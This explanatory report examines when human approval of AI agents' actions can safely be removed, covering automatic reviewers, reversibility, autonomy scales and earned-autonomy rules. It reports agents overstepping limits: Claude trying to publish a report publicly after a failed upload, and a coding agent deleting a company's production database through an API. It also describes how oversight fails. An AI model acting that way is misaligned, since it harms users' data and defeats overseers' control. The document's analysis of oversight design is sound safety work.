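# When human approval of AI agents' actions can safely be removed

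## Approval checkpoints and the ways of removing them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Because these actions have consequences, the people who deploy agents often add approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person, the reviewer, to approve or refuse its next action, its plan or its finished work. Checkpoints slow the work down, and a reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Developers have therefore begun to remove checkpoints, but they disagree about which ones can be removed safely and what evidence should decide this.

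Much of the experience with AI agents so far comes from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in a sample of almost a million.

### One bug fix and where it can stop

Suppose a shop's invoices charge tax twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the code, runs the tests to reproduce the fault, edits two files, installs a library and runs the tests again. Then it pushes the change to the repository (the shared store of the project's code) and opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the main version). After the merge, a script deploys the new version to the servers that customers use.

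The developer can put a checkpoint before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode for this, which according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* requires approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The reviewer sees the exact command before it takes effect, but mostly in isolation from the agent's other actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be fine in isolation and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the developer has told the agent to keep customer data inside the company. The agent copies some real invoices into a test folder, which looks harmless. An hour later it pushes the folder to a public repository, which also looks harmless if the reviewer doesn't remember that the invoices are in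 it.

A developer can also approve the agent's plan instead of each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and it cannot edit the source until the developer approves. The developer reviews one page instead of perhaps forty commands, and can catch a misunderstanding before the agent changes any code. For example, if an invoice charges tax twice, the plan may show that the agent intends to hide the second tax line without removing the extra charge. But a plan covers only what the agent foresaw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, a step that no reviewer of the original plan would have seen. An automatic check stopped it.

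The developer can also wait for the finished result and review the pull request. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the developer whose review its own agent, Copilot, requests, so a colleague must approve as well (*Review Copilot output*). Some effects of the agent's actions do not show up in the result, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reading the agent's log of steps afterwards is only a partial remedy, since participants in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but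 important errors when they worked from such a log.

Besides approving the plan or the result, people can approve intermediate steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since one early error can spread and force a restart. Checkpoints can also be conditional. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely until it meets a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

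The deployment should have its own approval checkpoint because it is the action that reaches customers. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how a project can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve, and can bar whoever started a deployment from approving it. Until someone approves, the deployment job cannot access the secrets (keys and passwords) stored for that environment, so the checkpoint does not depend on the agent choosing to stop.

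### What approval is for

Approval lets users stop errors, such as the command that would wipe the invoice database, but much of it serves to confirm what the user wants. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports from volunteers, but the gap is wide. Users often have not fully worked out what they want until they see a proposal, and 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

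Approval also establishes who is responsible. If the invoices are still wrong on Monday, the company knows who decided to ship the fix, and GitHub's restrictions on self-approval ensure that a second person has signed off on it. Approval can serve this purpose even when the reviewer catches nothing, but the responsibility is then rather hollow, because the reviewer answers for a harm they could not have prevented.

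The last purpose of a checkpoint is to gather evidence about how good the agent is. Each approval, refusal and correction adds to this evidence, and a later decision to remove the checkpoint may rest on it. Few people collect it; only 20% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues logged or audited agent actions. The evidence may also be unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a system could learn from behaviour, so that if a user always approves web searches, the agent stops asking about them. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue, and about a third of the practitioners in their survey admitted to having become less careful over time. Their position is stronger, because an approval given without thought, usually known as rubber-stamping, carries almost no information about the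 action.

A substitute for a checkpoint may therefore do one of these jobs well and another not at all. A program that screens commands might stop more errors than a tired developer, but it cannot be held responsible for the deployment or apply preferences the developer never stated.

### Five ways to take a checkpoint out

The simplest way to remove an approval checkpoint is to turn it off. By default, when Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, the project's automated test and build scripts do not run until a person presses a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators drop this step. GitHub says that the scripts may have access to secrets, but that waiting for approval delays the test results. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode goes much further and turns off nearly all prompts and safety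 checks.

One option is to keep the checkpoint but replace the human reviewer with a program, usually another AI model, that allows or blocks the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a second agent rules on requests to go beyond the working area. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the limits on the agent stay the same. Automatic reviewers can also approve finished work. Since September, an approval by GitHub's Copilot can count toward the number required to merge a pull request (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths, and new changes cancel the approval.

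With sampled review, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and a person later checks a chosen share of its actions. If the agent takes 400 actions in a day and the reviewer reads 20 of them at random, the reviewer has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing any single bad action. That may be enough to spot a habit, such as writing sloppy tests, but it is almost useless against one catastrophic command, which will already have run before the review. Sampling also requires a complete log of the agent's actions, which most developers say they do not keep.

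When people approve an agent's plan instead of each action, one large decision replaces many small ones. In Claude Code, the prompt that approves a plan can also switch the session to automatic review, which removes most of the approval prompts that would have followed.

Finally, a developer can exempt some classes of actions with similar consequences and keep approval for the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes three tiers: web searches and file reads run automatically, drafting an email sends the user a notice to read later, and high-risk, costly or irreversible actions wait for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, using fixed rules to deny some and allow others, and leaving the rest to a person. It also warns that broad classes block safe actions, while narrow ones become a burden to maintain.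 Anthropic's list of what its automatic reviewer blocks by default illustrates the maintenance problem, with dozens of entries, some of which have exceptions to their exceptions.

Real products mix these methods. If the tax fix runs in Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits in the project folder skip review. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions, and its default rules let it approve installing a library that the project already lists, pushing the changes and opening the pull request. The same rules keep human checkpoints for the two steps that matter most in this job. They block a merge that no human has approved and a production deployment that the developer has not specifically asked for.

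### Five terms

Two numbers describe how well a human or automatic reviewer works. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it stops. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer refuses 6 of the harmful ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%, but 19 of the 25 refusals were mistakes. When harmful requests are rare, even a modest false alarm rate makes most refusals mistakes, which is one reason users come to resent a cautious reviewer. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one that approves everything raises no false alarms but also catches nothing.

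A reversible action is one whose effects someone can easily undo. Editing a file is reversible if Git, the program that tracks versions of code, holds the earlier copy, but sending an email to a customer is not. Reversibility often depends on the setting. For example, a deleted folder can be restored only if it was backed up. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that average rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones.

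Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, such as restricted permissions, a spending cap or an isolated test environment. These limits restrict how far an action's effects can spread, while approval determines whether the action runs at all. An agent that works on a copy of the invoice system with no network connection cannot email customers, even if someone approves the email.

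A track record is the logged results of an agent's past work on one kind of task in one setting. If colleagues merged 180 of the agent's last 200 fixes to the invoice code without changes and corrected or rejected the other 20, its correction rate is 10%. That rate is decent evidence of how well the agent will handle the next invoice fix, but weak evidence of how well it will handle a database migration or invoice code at another company.

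### Why the question has become pressing

Agents have spread quickly and now work for long stretches. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Anthropic says its models can run for hours on large tasks. The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents working overnight, and its engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. If such an agent needed approval before each action, it would sit idle until someone was awake to give it.

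During the day, the difficulty is the number of requests. According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Giving 200 requests thirty seconds of thought each would take 100 minutes. Most people do not take that long, as users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they see. Checking the finished code instead helps only to a limited extent. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents write.

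Companies have begun removing approval checkpoints before the debate over doing so is settled. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers. It has since extended that default to interactive terminal sessions on all plans, except for organisations that use its configuration for health data. Developers who keep the default settings now start without most of the action-by-action checkpoints.

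### Four views and the facts between them

One view is that agents should need human approval only for irreversible or far-reaching actions. Another is that agents should earn autonomy through their record, so the checkpoint for a kind of task would be removed once an agent has done enough of that work well. Some would replace the human with an automatic reviewer, arguing that a program can examine every request and does not get tired. Others hold that human approval should be kept but improved, with fewer and clearer requests that a person can judge.

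These positions overlap, and much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is how many harmful actions human reviewers catch, compared with a program checking the same requests. If reviewers catch few, the case for repair is weaker unless better requests would help them catch more. The case for exempting only the safe classes is weaker too, because that scheme leaves the most dangerous actions to human judgment. Another question is how much a clean record can prove about a harm that occurs once in ten thousand actions. If it proves very little, earned autonomy suits only tasks where failures do little damage or happen often enough to count, regardless of what medicine and driving schools do with their trainees. It is also unclear whether anyone can sort actions by reversibility in advance, since harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Finally, there is the question of what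 happened where organisations removed approval in stages, including whether they noticed trouble and could restore the checkpoint in time, with reviewers who still knew the work. An organisation needs less proof beforehand if it can quickly reverse the removal.

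## The view that approval should depend on what the agent can do and undo

People who tie approval to consequences think developers should decide which model to use and when to require approval separately. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which tempts developers to drop some approval checkpoints when one comes out. But while an agent's performance depends largely on its model, its developer decides how often it must stop and ask. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. By that definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a very limited one can have a lot, for example if it runs calculations in the background all day and can use only a calculator.

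A small calculation supports looking at consequences first. Ignoring false alarms, a checkpoint saves about p × c × L per action, where p is the probability that the action is harmful, c is the reviewer's catch rate and L is the loss if the action goes through. Suppose a bank's agent writes notes in case files and also releases payments, 1 in 100 of its actions is wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each review costs a dollar of the reviewer's time. If a wrong note costs $20 to find and fix, reviewing notes saves 12 cents per note, which is less than the review costs. If a wrong payment loses $4,000, reviewing payments saves $24 per payment. If the agent is then upgraded to a model that errs a tenth as often, reviewing payments still saves $2.40 each, so the bank should keep that checkpoint. It should have removed the checkpoint on notes even before the upgrade.

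The loss from an error differs between actions by factors of hundreds or thousands, and a developer can lower it with a spending cap or a backup without learning more about the model. The error rate is much harder to estimate when errors are rare, but the decision to require approval still depends on it. At one error in 10,000, reviewing a payment saves an average of 24 cents, and a bank that cared only about average losses would remove that checkpoint too.

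### Autonomy scales

Engineers drew up scales of autonomy long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation. At step five of their ten-step scale, the computer acts if the human approves, and at step six it notifies the human in time for them to stop the action.

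The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). SAE's summary, *Automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and notes that one vehicle can operate at different levels, depending on which feature is engaged. Likewise, an agent's level describes an arrangement without endorsing it, and the same coding agent may edit files on its own but wait for approval before it deploys.

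Reavis (2026) adapted the SAE levels to agents in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Reavis argues that the level alone does not determine the risk. An agent that acts alone within set boundaries poses less risk if its actions are easy to reverse than if it moves money. An agent that moves money also needs limits on amounts and vendors.

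### One research task at five levels

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. In their example, the user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it has the same model and tools at every level.

When the user is the operator (L1), the agent mostly waits while the user plans the work and opens the search engine. The agent suggests queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. When the user is a collaborator (L2), they edit the agent's plan directly and divide up the work, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part.

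A user acting as a consultant (L3) can no longer take over. The agent plans and does the research, and the user influences it through comments, for example by telling it to hold off on the data analysis until the user has seen its research questions. The agent also asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further.

The agent contacts an approver (L4) only when it is stuck or before it does something consequential. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a site. The agent then picks its own sources and datasets, asks for a password or an access key when it needs one, and checks the format of the report before writing it. An observer (L5) can read the activity log but can affect the work only by pressing an emergency off switch. The agent delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts.

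Each step up removes particular checkpoints. The user stops reviewing the plan at L4, and the last approvals disappear at L5. Feng and colleagues do not treat the higher levels as better, and they think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They would consider L5 mainly where the agent works in a closed environment or where a user's interventions would make the result worse.

They also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would apply to one set of tools in one environment, so adding a tool that can change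 a database would require renewing it.

A certificate of this kind would confirm how often the agent involves its user, but not whether the user's involvement does any good. Feng and colleagues warn that if an L4 agent can do something dangerous after one quick click of approval, it is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no click.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) take up that worry in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft circulated in September that sets out a scheme for banks. Several of them work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

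A profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, permissions, settings and owner. Its core is a claim that the agent works reliably for a stated autonomy tier, operating domain, set of action classes and set of controls. Each part of the claim must be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong.

The tiers depend on what the agent does and who takes over when it cannot continue. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, like a tool that drafts a summary for an analyst to publish. At T1 a person starts each action separately. At T2 the agent carries out a task with many steps, but a person approves every material action. A loan agent can check an applicant's credit and income, for example, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A trade-surveillance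 agent, for instance, closes low-scoring alerts itself and escalates any that involve a restricted security. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks anything outside the agent's limits, and if the agent fails, the system enters a safe state that the bank has tested. Card-fraud systems that approve or decline purchases within milliseconds work this way. If nobody has specified the agent's limits, the deployment counts as unprofiled, and the bank must fix it, suspend it or formally accept the risk.

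These numbers mean little outside their own scale. A person who approves every action is at T2 on this scale and Level 1 on Reavis's, while Feng and colleagues' "approver", who sees only a few actions, is at L4.

The operating domain is the setting in which the claim holds, including the use, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 possible uses in finance. An agent should notice when a request falls outside its domain. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle margin calls (demands that an investor add money to cover losses).

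The profile then lists which of twelve action classes the agent may and may not use. The classes run from reading data to creating other agents, roughly in order of how hard the actions are to undo and how much else they can trigger. Based on actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous agent that can only read less risky than an assistant that prepares wire transfers for one-click approval, but they add that access to sensitive data can change this.

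Containment is layered because controls in different places catch different failures. The model can write out its plan and flag irreversible steps before it acts. Its tools can have narrow permissions and transaction caps. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, contains the approval checkpoints and logs. The surrounding environment provides isolation and rollback. Multi-agent systems need another layer to limit what one agent can pass to the next, and platforms where staff build their own agents need one to register and update those agents. Human approval is only one of the 55 controls in the catalogue.

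Some tests set minimum requirements, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, and a good average cannot make up for missing one. For example, an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts fails if it invents a fact in a draft report, however good its other reports are.

There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank describes the deployment from its own documents and settings, without running anything. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the same tests. Each part of the claim gets its own level, and the whole profile takes the lowest. If outsiders have verified the agent's permissions but the bank has only asserted that its reviewers pay attention, the profile is at Level 1.

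A profile also expires. In the draft's examples it lasts for a month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The changes that normally void it are:

- a new operating domain
- a more consequential class of action
- the loss of a critical control
- new access, or a new owner
- new ways for agents to delegate to one another
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour the bank tested

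If the agent runs on a shared platform, a material change to the platform also voids the profiles of every agent on it. Under this scheme, upgrading an agent's model therefore leads to retesting rather than more autonomy.

### When the approvals are reflexive

Hsu and colleagues place a deployment in T2 only if its approval log shows that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept proposals by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, even though the software still requires approval for every material action. A bank can also check its reviewers by slipping in wrong but harmless proposals.

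The tests are different at T3, the higher tier, where the bank must measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how quickly someone responds, and how long that person needs to take competent control of the task. A bank cannot avoid these tests by citing an approval button that its staff press without reading.

Deciding when approval is reflexive is harder. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all the prompts they see, perhaps because they have stopped reading them or because the agent mostly proposes sensible things. Hsu and colleagues list several indicators, including the time reviewers take and the share of proposals they edit, but acknowledge that the thresholds still need validation in the field. Labelling the agent T3 may also be too generous, because a proper T3 agent can recognise when it needs help, whereas an agent built to stop before every write may never have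 needed that ability. If its reviewer is inattentive, such an agent effectively has no approver and none of the safeguards that T4 requires.

This is why Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-contained T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human fallback. They cite decades of automation research, which found that people who supervise a competent machine become slow and disengaged, so they are a poor last defence when it fails. The T4 agent depends instead on software limits that the bank can test in advance. The argument is plausible, but the draft contains no measured comparison of the two arrangements. The argument is strongest where stopping does little harm. If a card-fraud system can't classify a purchase confidently, it can decline it, and the customer can try another card. A payment agent can also stop safely before it sends the money, but stopping afterwards won't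 recover a payment that has gone to the wrong person.

### Which checkpoints a payment agent could lose

One of the draft's examples is a bank's agent for payment exceptions, which are payments that fail or need repair. Suppose a customer's $4,000 transfer has failed because two digits of the account number were swapped. The table applies the view to each of the twelve classes in order.

| Action class | In this case | How hard to undo, according to Hsu and colleagues | Approval checkpoint |
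|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up the failed payment | Not applicable | Can go |
| Analyse | Compare it with earlier payments | Not applicable | Can go |
| Draft | Write a message for staff to send | Fully reversible | Can go |
| Recommend | Suggest the corrected number | Fully reversible | Can go |
| Write internally | Add a note to the case file | Reversible | Can go if the file keeps old versions |
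| Commit internally | Close the case | Semi-reversible | Can go if staff can reopen it in time |
| Communicate externally | Email the customer | Hard to reverse | Stays |
| Make a bounded transaction | Put a hold on the payment | Partially reversible | Can go below a cap on amount and time |
| Move funds | Send the corrected payment | Irreversible | Stays |
| File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | Stays |
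| Change access or infrastructure | Extend its own permissions | Irreversible, adds to risk | Give the agent no such permission |
| Delegate | Create a helper agent | Adds to risk | Give the agent no such permission |

Most of the agent's work on this case needs no approval, so the reviewer can concentrate on the email and the payment. The actions in the last two rows need no reviewer either, because the agent lacks the credentials to take them. The bank in the draft is stricter. It keeps the agent at T2 and lets it read, analyse, draft and write internally, but prohibits it from moving funds or contacting customers. When the vendor ships a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

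Even the easy rows depend on details. In the United States, for example, a loan agent that runs a formal credit check does more than read the applicant's file, because the check leaves an entry there that other lenders can see.

### Judging reversibility in advance

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The database was on Railway, a cloud host. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who delete a storage volume in the company's dashboard have 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead sent its command through the API, where deletion took effect immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reported that the backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent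 that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Someone who judged from the dashboard that volume deletion was reversible would have been wrong about the programming interface, which the agent used. But the case also supports the view, because Railway (2026) made deletion through the programming interface reversible by extending the 48-hour delay to it. This protects all its customers from this kind of mistake without requiring them to approve agents' actions.

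*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further step can put things right at a known cost), hard to recover and irreversible. An action counts as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. By that standard, the PocketOS deletion was at best hard to recover, since the company could not get its data back without Railway's help.

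Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then rated 148 of them with suggestions from an AI model, and the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. Of the rest, 67 were rated higher, meaning harder to undo, and 6 lower. These figures are not an error rate, because Sufi is one of the authors, approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches and saw a sample that overrepresented borderline tools. But the mismatches do suggest that the definitions leave much to judgment, such as whether to count a notification that someone may already have read. The labels that tool developers supply are not a safe substitute. Where the two sets of labels could be compared, the developers' labels would have let 20 tools run without approval that Waghmare and Sufi's list would have stopped.

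Undoing an action can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed the same file, and the researchers restored the saved copy, which erased the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. A more careful method merged the versions, keeping the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph and otherwise leaving the file alone. An action that is easy to undo at first may therefore become hard to undo after a day of other people's work.

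One response is to work out how to undo an action before allowing it. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and generates recovery steps that the reviewer can inspect before approving the action. A developer could go further and require a successful test of those steps before exempting a class of actions from approval. A customer who wants to classify an agent's actions will find little public information about recovery. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers and other public documents about agents and found that only 2 clearly described recovery, while 40 clearly described how agents use tools. Developers may have recovery methods that they do not publish.

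### Harmless steps that add up

Classifying actions one at a time misses cases like the invoices that were copied into a test folder and later published. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) calls these session-level action risks. The same problem can arise when several agents work together. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so together they do something none of them could do alone. Hsu and colleagues would test such a system as a whole.

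Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under different approval rules. In 29 of the runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that paused the agent only before high-severity actions would have paused it before 9 of those 29 actions, and a rule that distinguished reading from writing would have paused it before 18. Under a third rule, once the agent had read any data, it had to pause before any action that could send data to a destination not on an approved list. This rule would have paused it before all 29, with nine more pauses than the read/write rule across 1,209 harmless runs. All the extra coverage comes from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and a pause helps only if the reviewer then refuses. The result still counts against the simplest version of the view, in which people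 approve only the most severe actions.

It also raises doubts about how much work following the view would save. The third rule would have paused the harmless runs 1,904 times, or at about 22% of the agent's calls. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The tasks were different, but the gap is probably also partly due to Waghmare and Sufi's rule pausing for actions that someone can put right at a cost or with help. A company that narrows the rule to get fewer prompts lets more of those actions through without review.

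### No rule for moving up

Suppose a bank has classified its agent's actions correctly and wants to move the agent from T2 to T3. The scales describe T2 and T3 but contain no rule for moving from one to the other. Reavis even leaves open how an auditor would verify that an agent operates at its claimed level.

Feng and colleagues suggest a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it gradually more help until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. But this makes the level depend on capability again. An agent that completes every task alone would be rated L5, even if its developer had designed it to ask before each step. The test measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, not how much checking it needs to avoid harm. Feng and colleagues also don't say what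 the success rate should be.

Hsu and colleagues' profile comes closer, because it sets minimums and requires tests that match the tier. But they leave the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators, and their assurance levels rate the evidence for the current arrangement, not for a looser one. They describe compiling profiles for real deployments as the next step, so no results yet show which measures predict incidents. For the payment agent, this view implies that the bank should remove approval for case notes before removing it for payments. The bank still has to decide how many correct payments, if any, would justify letting the agent send the next one without approval.

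## The view that agents should earn autonomy through their record

Supporters of earned autonomy would let the bank's payment agent send money without approval once it had sent enough payments correctly under supervision. Researchers from AI companies, universities and governments who met in Singapore in May 2026 included this idea in their principle on human oversight, under which the people who run agents can relax approval requirements when the agents demonstrate reliability. They want developers to base these requirements on measured performance instead of fixing them in advance, though they concede that regulation does not yet account for this approach. Many users already do something similar informally. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approved more actions automatically, but also interrupted their agents more often.

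Supporters favor this view mainly because a record measures how an agent performs in its actual job. A log of how an agent handled 500 failed payments at a bank shows how well it deals with that bank's customers and systems, whereas a benchmark tests a model on tasks from elsewhere. The log also takes little extra work to collect, because the approval process already produces it. Supporters also compare agents to apprentices and junior doctors, who gain independence as they prove themselves, although an agent may differ too much from a trainee for the comparison to help.

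### A research service that is waiting for evidence

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service where scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. The service has three autonomy levels. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it does the work but needs the user's confirmation for riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

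Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of actions to autopilot. By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but these exemptions are based on the actions' low consequences, not on the agent's record. It must ask before submitting any job to the cluster or writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where it could change the settings that limit its own permissions.

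Supporters of this view give resubmitting a job after a repair as an example of something an agent might one day do unattended. In one case, a job that reconstructs the first image of a black hole failed twice because three of the four software packages it needed had not built properly. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the job, which then ran without failing. If repairs like this nearly always worked without human correction, approving each resubmission would mostly add delay.

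The service records what happens after each failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help and how the next run ended. It also asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had not yet collected any answers when they wrote their paper. Most users so far have been the service's developers and collaborators who know the underlying software well, so a good early record might not carry over to other scientists. A job can also analyse the wrong data and still finish without errors.

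### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Thareja and colleagues do not say how much evidence would be enough. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a formula for promotion, which they say is missing from scales like the one by Feng and colleagues.

In this scheme, each of an agent's skills has its own tier, so an agent could write case notes autonomously while a person still approves all its payments. At first the agent only observes people at work. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise it to enter the sandbox tier, where a supervisor reviews every draft it writes. At the draft tier, its outputs are meant for real use, but a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. The autonomous tier removes this approval step. The agent performs the skill alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

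To decide on promotions above the sandbox, the system divides the agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive windows of N outputs that do not overlap. The correction rate of the latest window, W(t), is:

ρ(W(t)) = number of outputs in W(t) that a person corrected ÷ N

The skill moves up a tier only if it meets these conditions:

- **Improvement:** ρ(W(t)) < ρ(W(t−3)), so the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
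- **Ceiling:** ρ(W(t)) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest correction rate the organisation will accept.
- **Quality, if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer:** at least a share p of the outputs in the window reach a minimum score.
- **Authorisation:** a person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records this.

Weber and Taneja compare each window with the one three windows earlier, to allow for normal variation while still detecting real improvement. The condition suits an agent that learns on the job. Their system stores each correction and uses it to guide later outputs, so corrections should become rarer.

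The system demotes a skill without a human decision if its correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or if new requests differ too much from those the agent usually handles. The skill must then meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja give no values for the window size, the ceiling or the demotion limit.

### The rule with invented numbers

Suppose correcting the account numbers on failed payments is a skill at the draft tier, and the bank applies the rule to it. The numbers here are invented. A window is 50 payments, the ceiling is 6%, and at least 90% of outputs must reach the minimum quality score.

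| Window | Payments corrected | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Reached quality score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% | None | 72% | Too early |
| 2 | 7 | 14% | None | 78% | Too early |
| 3 | 5 | 10% | None | 82% | Too early |
| 4 | 4 | 8% | 18% | 90% | Above the ceiling |
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 14% | 88% | Quality too low |
| 6 | 2 | 4% | 10% | 94% | Eligible |

After 300 payments, the skill is eligible for autonomy, and the agent can send corrected payments without approval once a manager authorises it. If 6 of the next 50 payments are wrong, the true error rate is 12%, which is above the demotion limit of 10%, so the system should bring approval back. But nobody reviews every payment any more, so the correction rate includes only the errors that someone notices. If staff notice two of the six, the measured rate is 4% and the agent stays autonomous, unless the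 automatic monitoring detects the problem.

### When a perfect record does not qualify

A correction rate cannot fall below zero, so an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago fails the improvement condition now, however well it is doing. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that had worked flawlessly from its first payment.

An agent can also qualify for promotion and then stop qualifying. If its correction rates in six successive windows are 4%, 2%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%, it passes in windows 4 and 5 but fails in window 6, because its rate is no lower than in window 3. If the manager has not authorised the promotion by then, the agent can qualify again only by making a mistake and then achieving a lower correction rate three windows later. Weber and Taneja do not discuss this case.

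But comparing two small windows is a poor way to tell real improvement from chance, so an agent that has stopped improving can pass by luck. If each of an agent's outputs has a 4% chance of needing correction, then with windows of 50 outputs and a ceiling of 6%, it would pass both the improvement and ceiling conditions at about 39% of checks. It would have about a 77% chance of passing at least once in its first three checks.

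The bank could waive the improvement condition for a skill that has stayed below the ceiling for several windows. This would let the flawless agent through, but also an agent whose reviewer had never corrected anything, which the strict version happens to block.

### What the pilot tested

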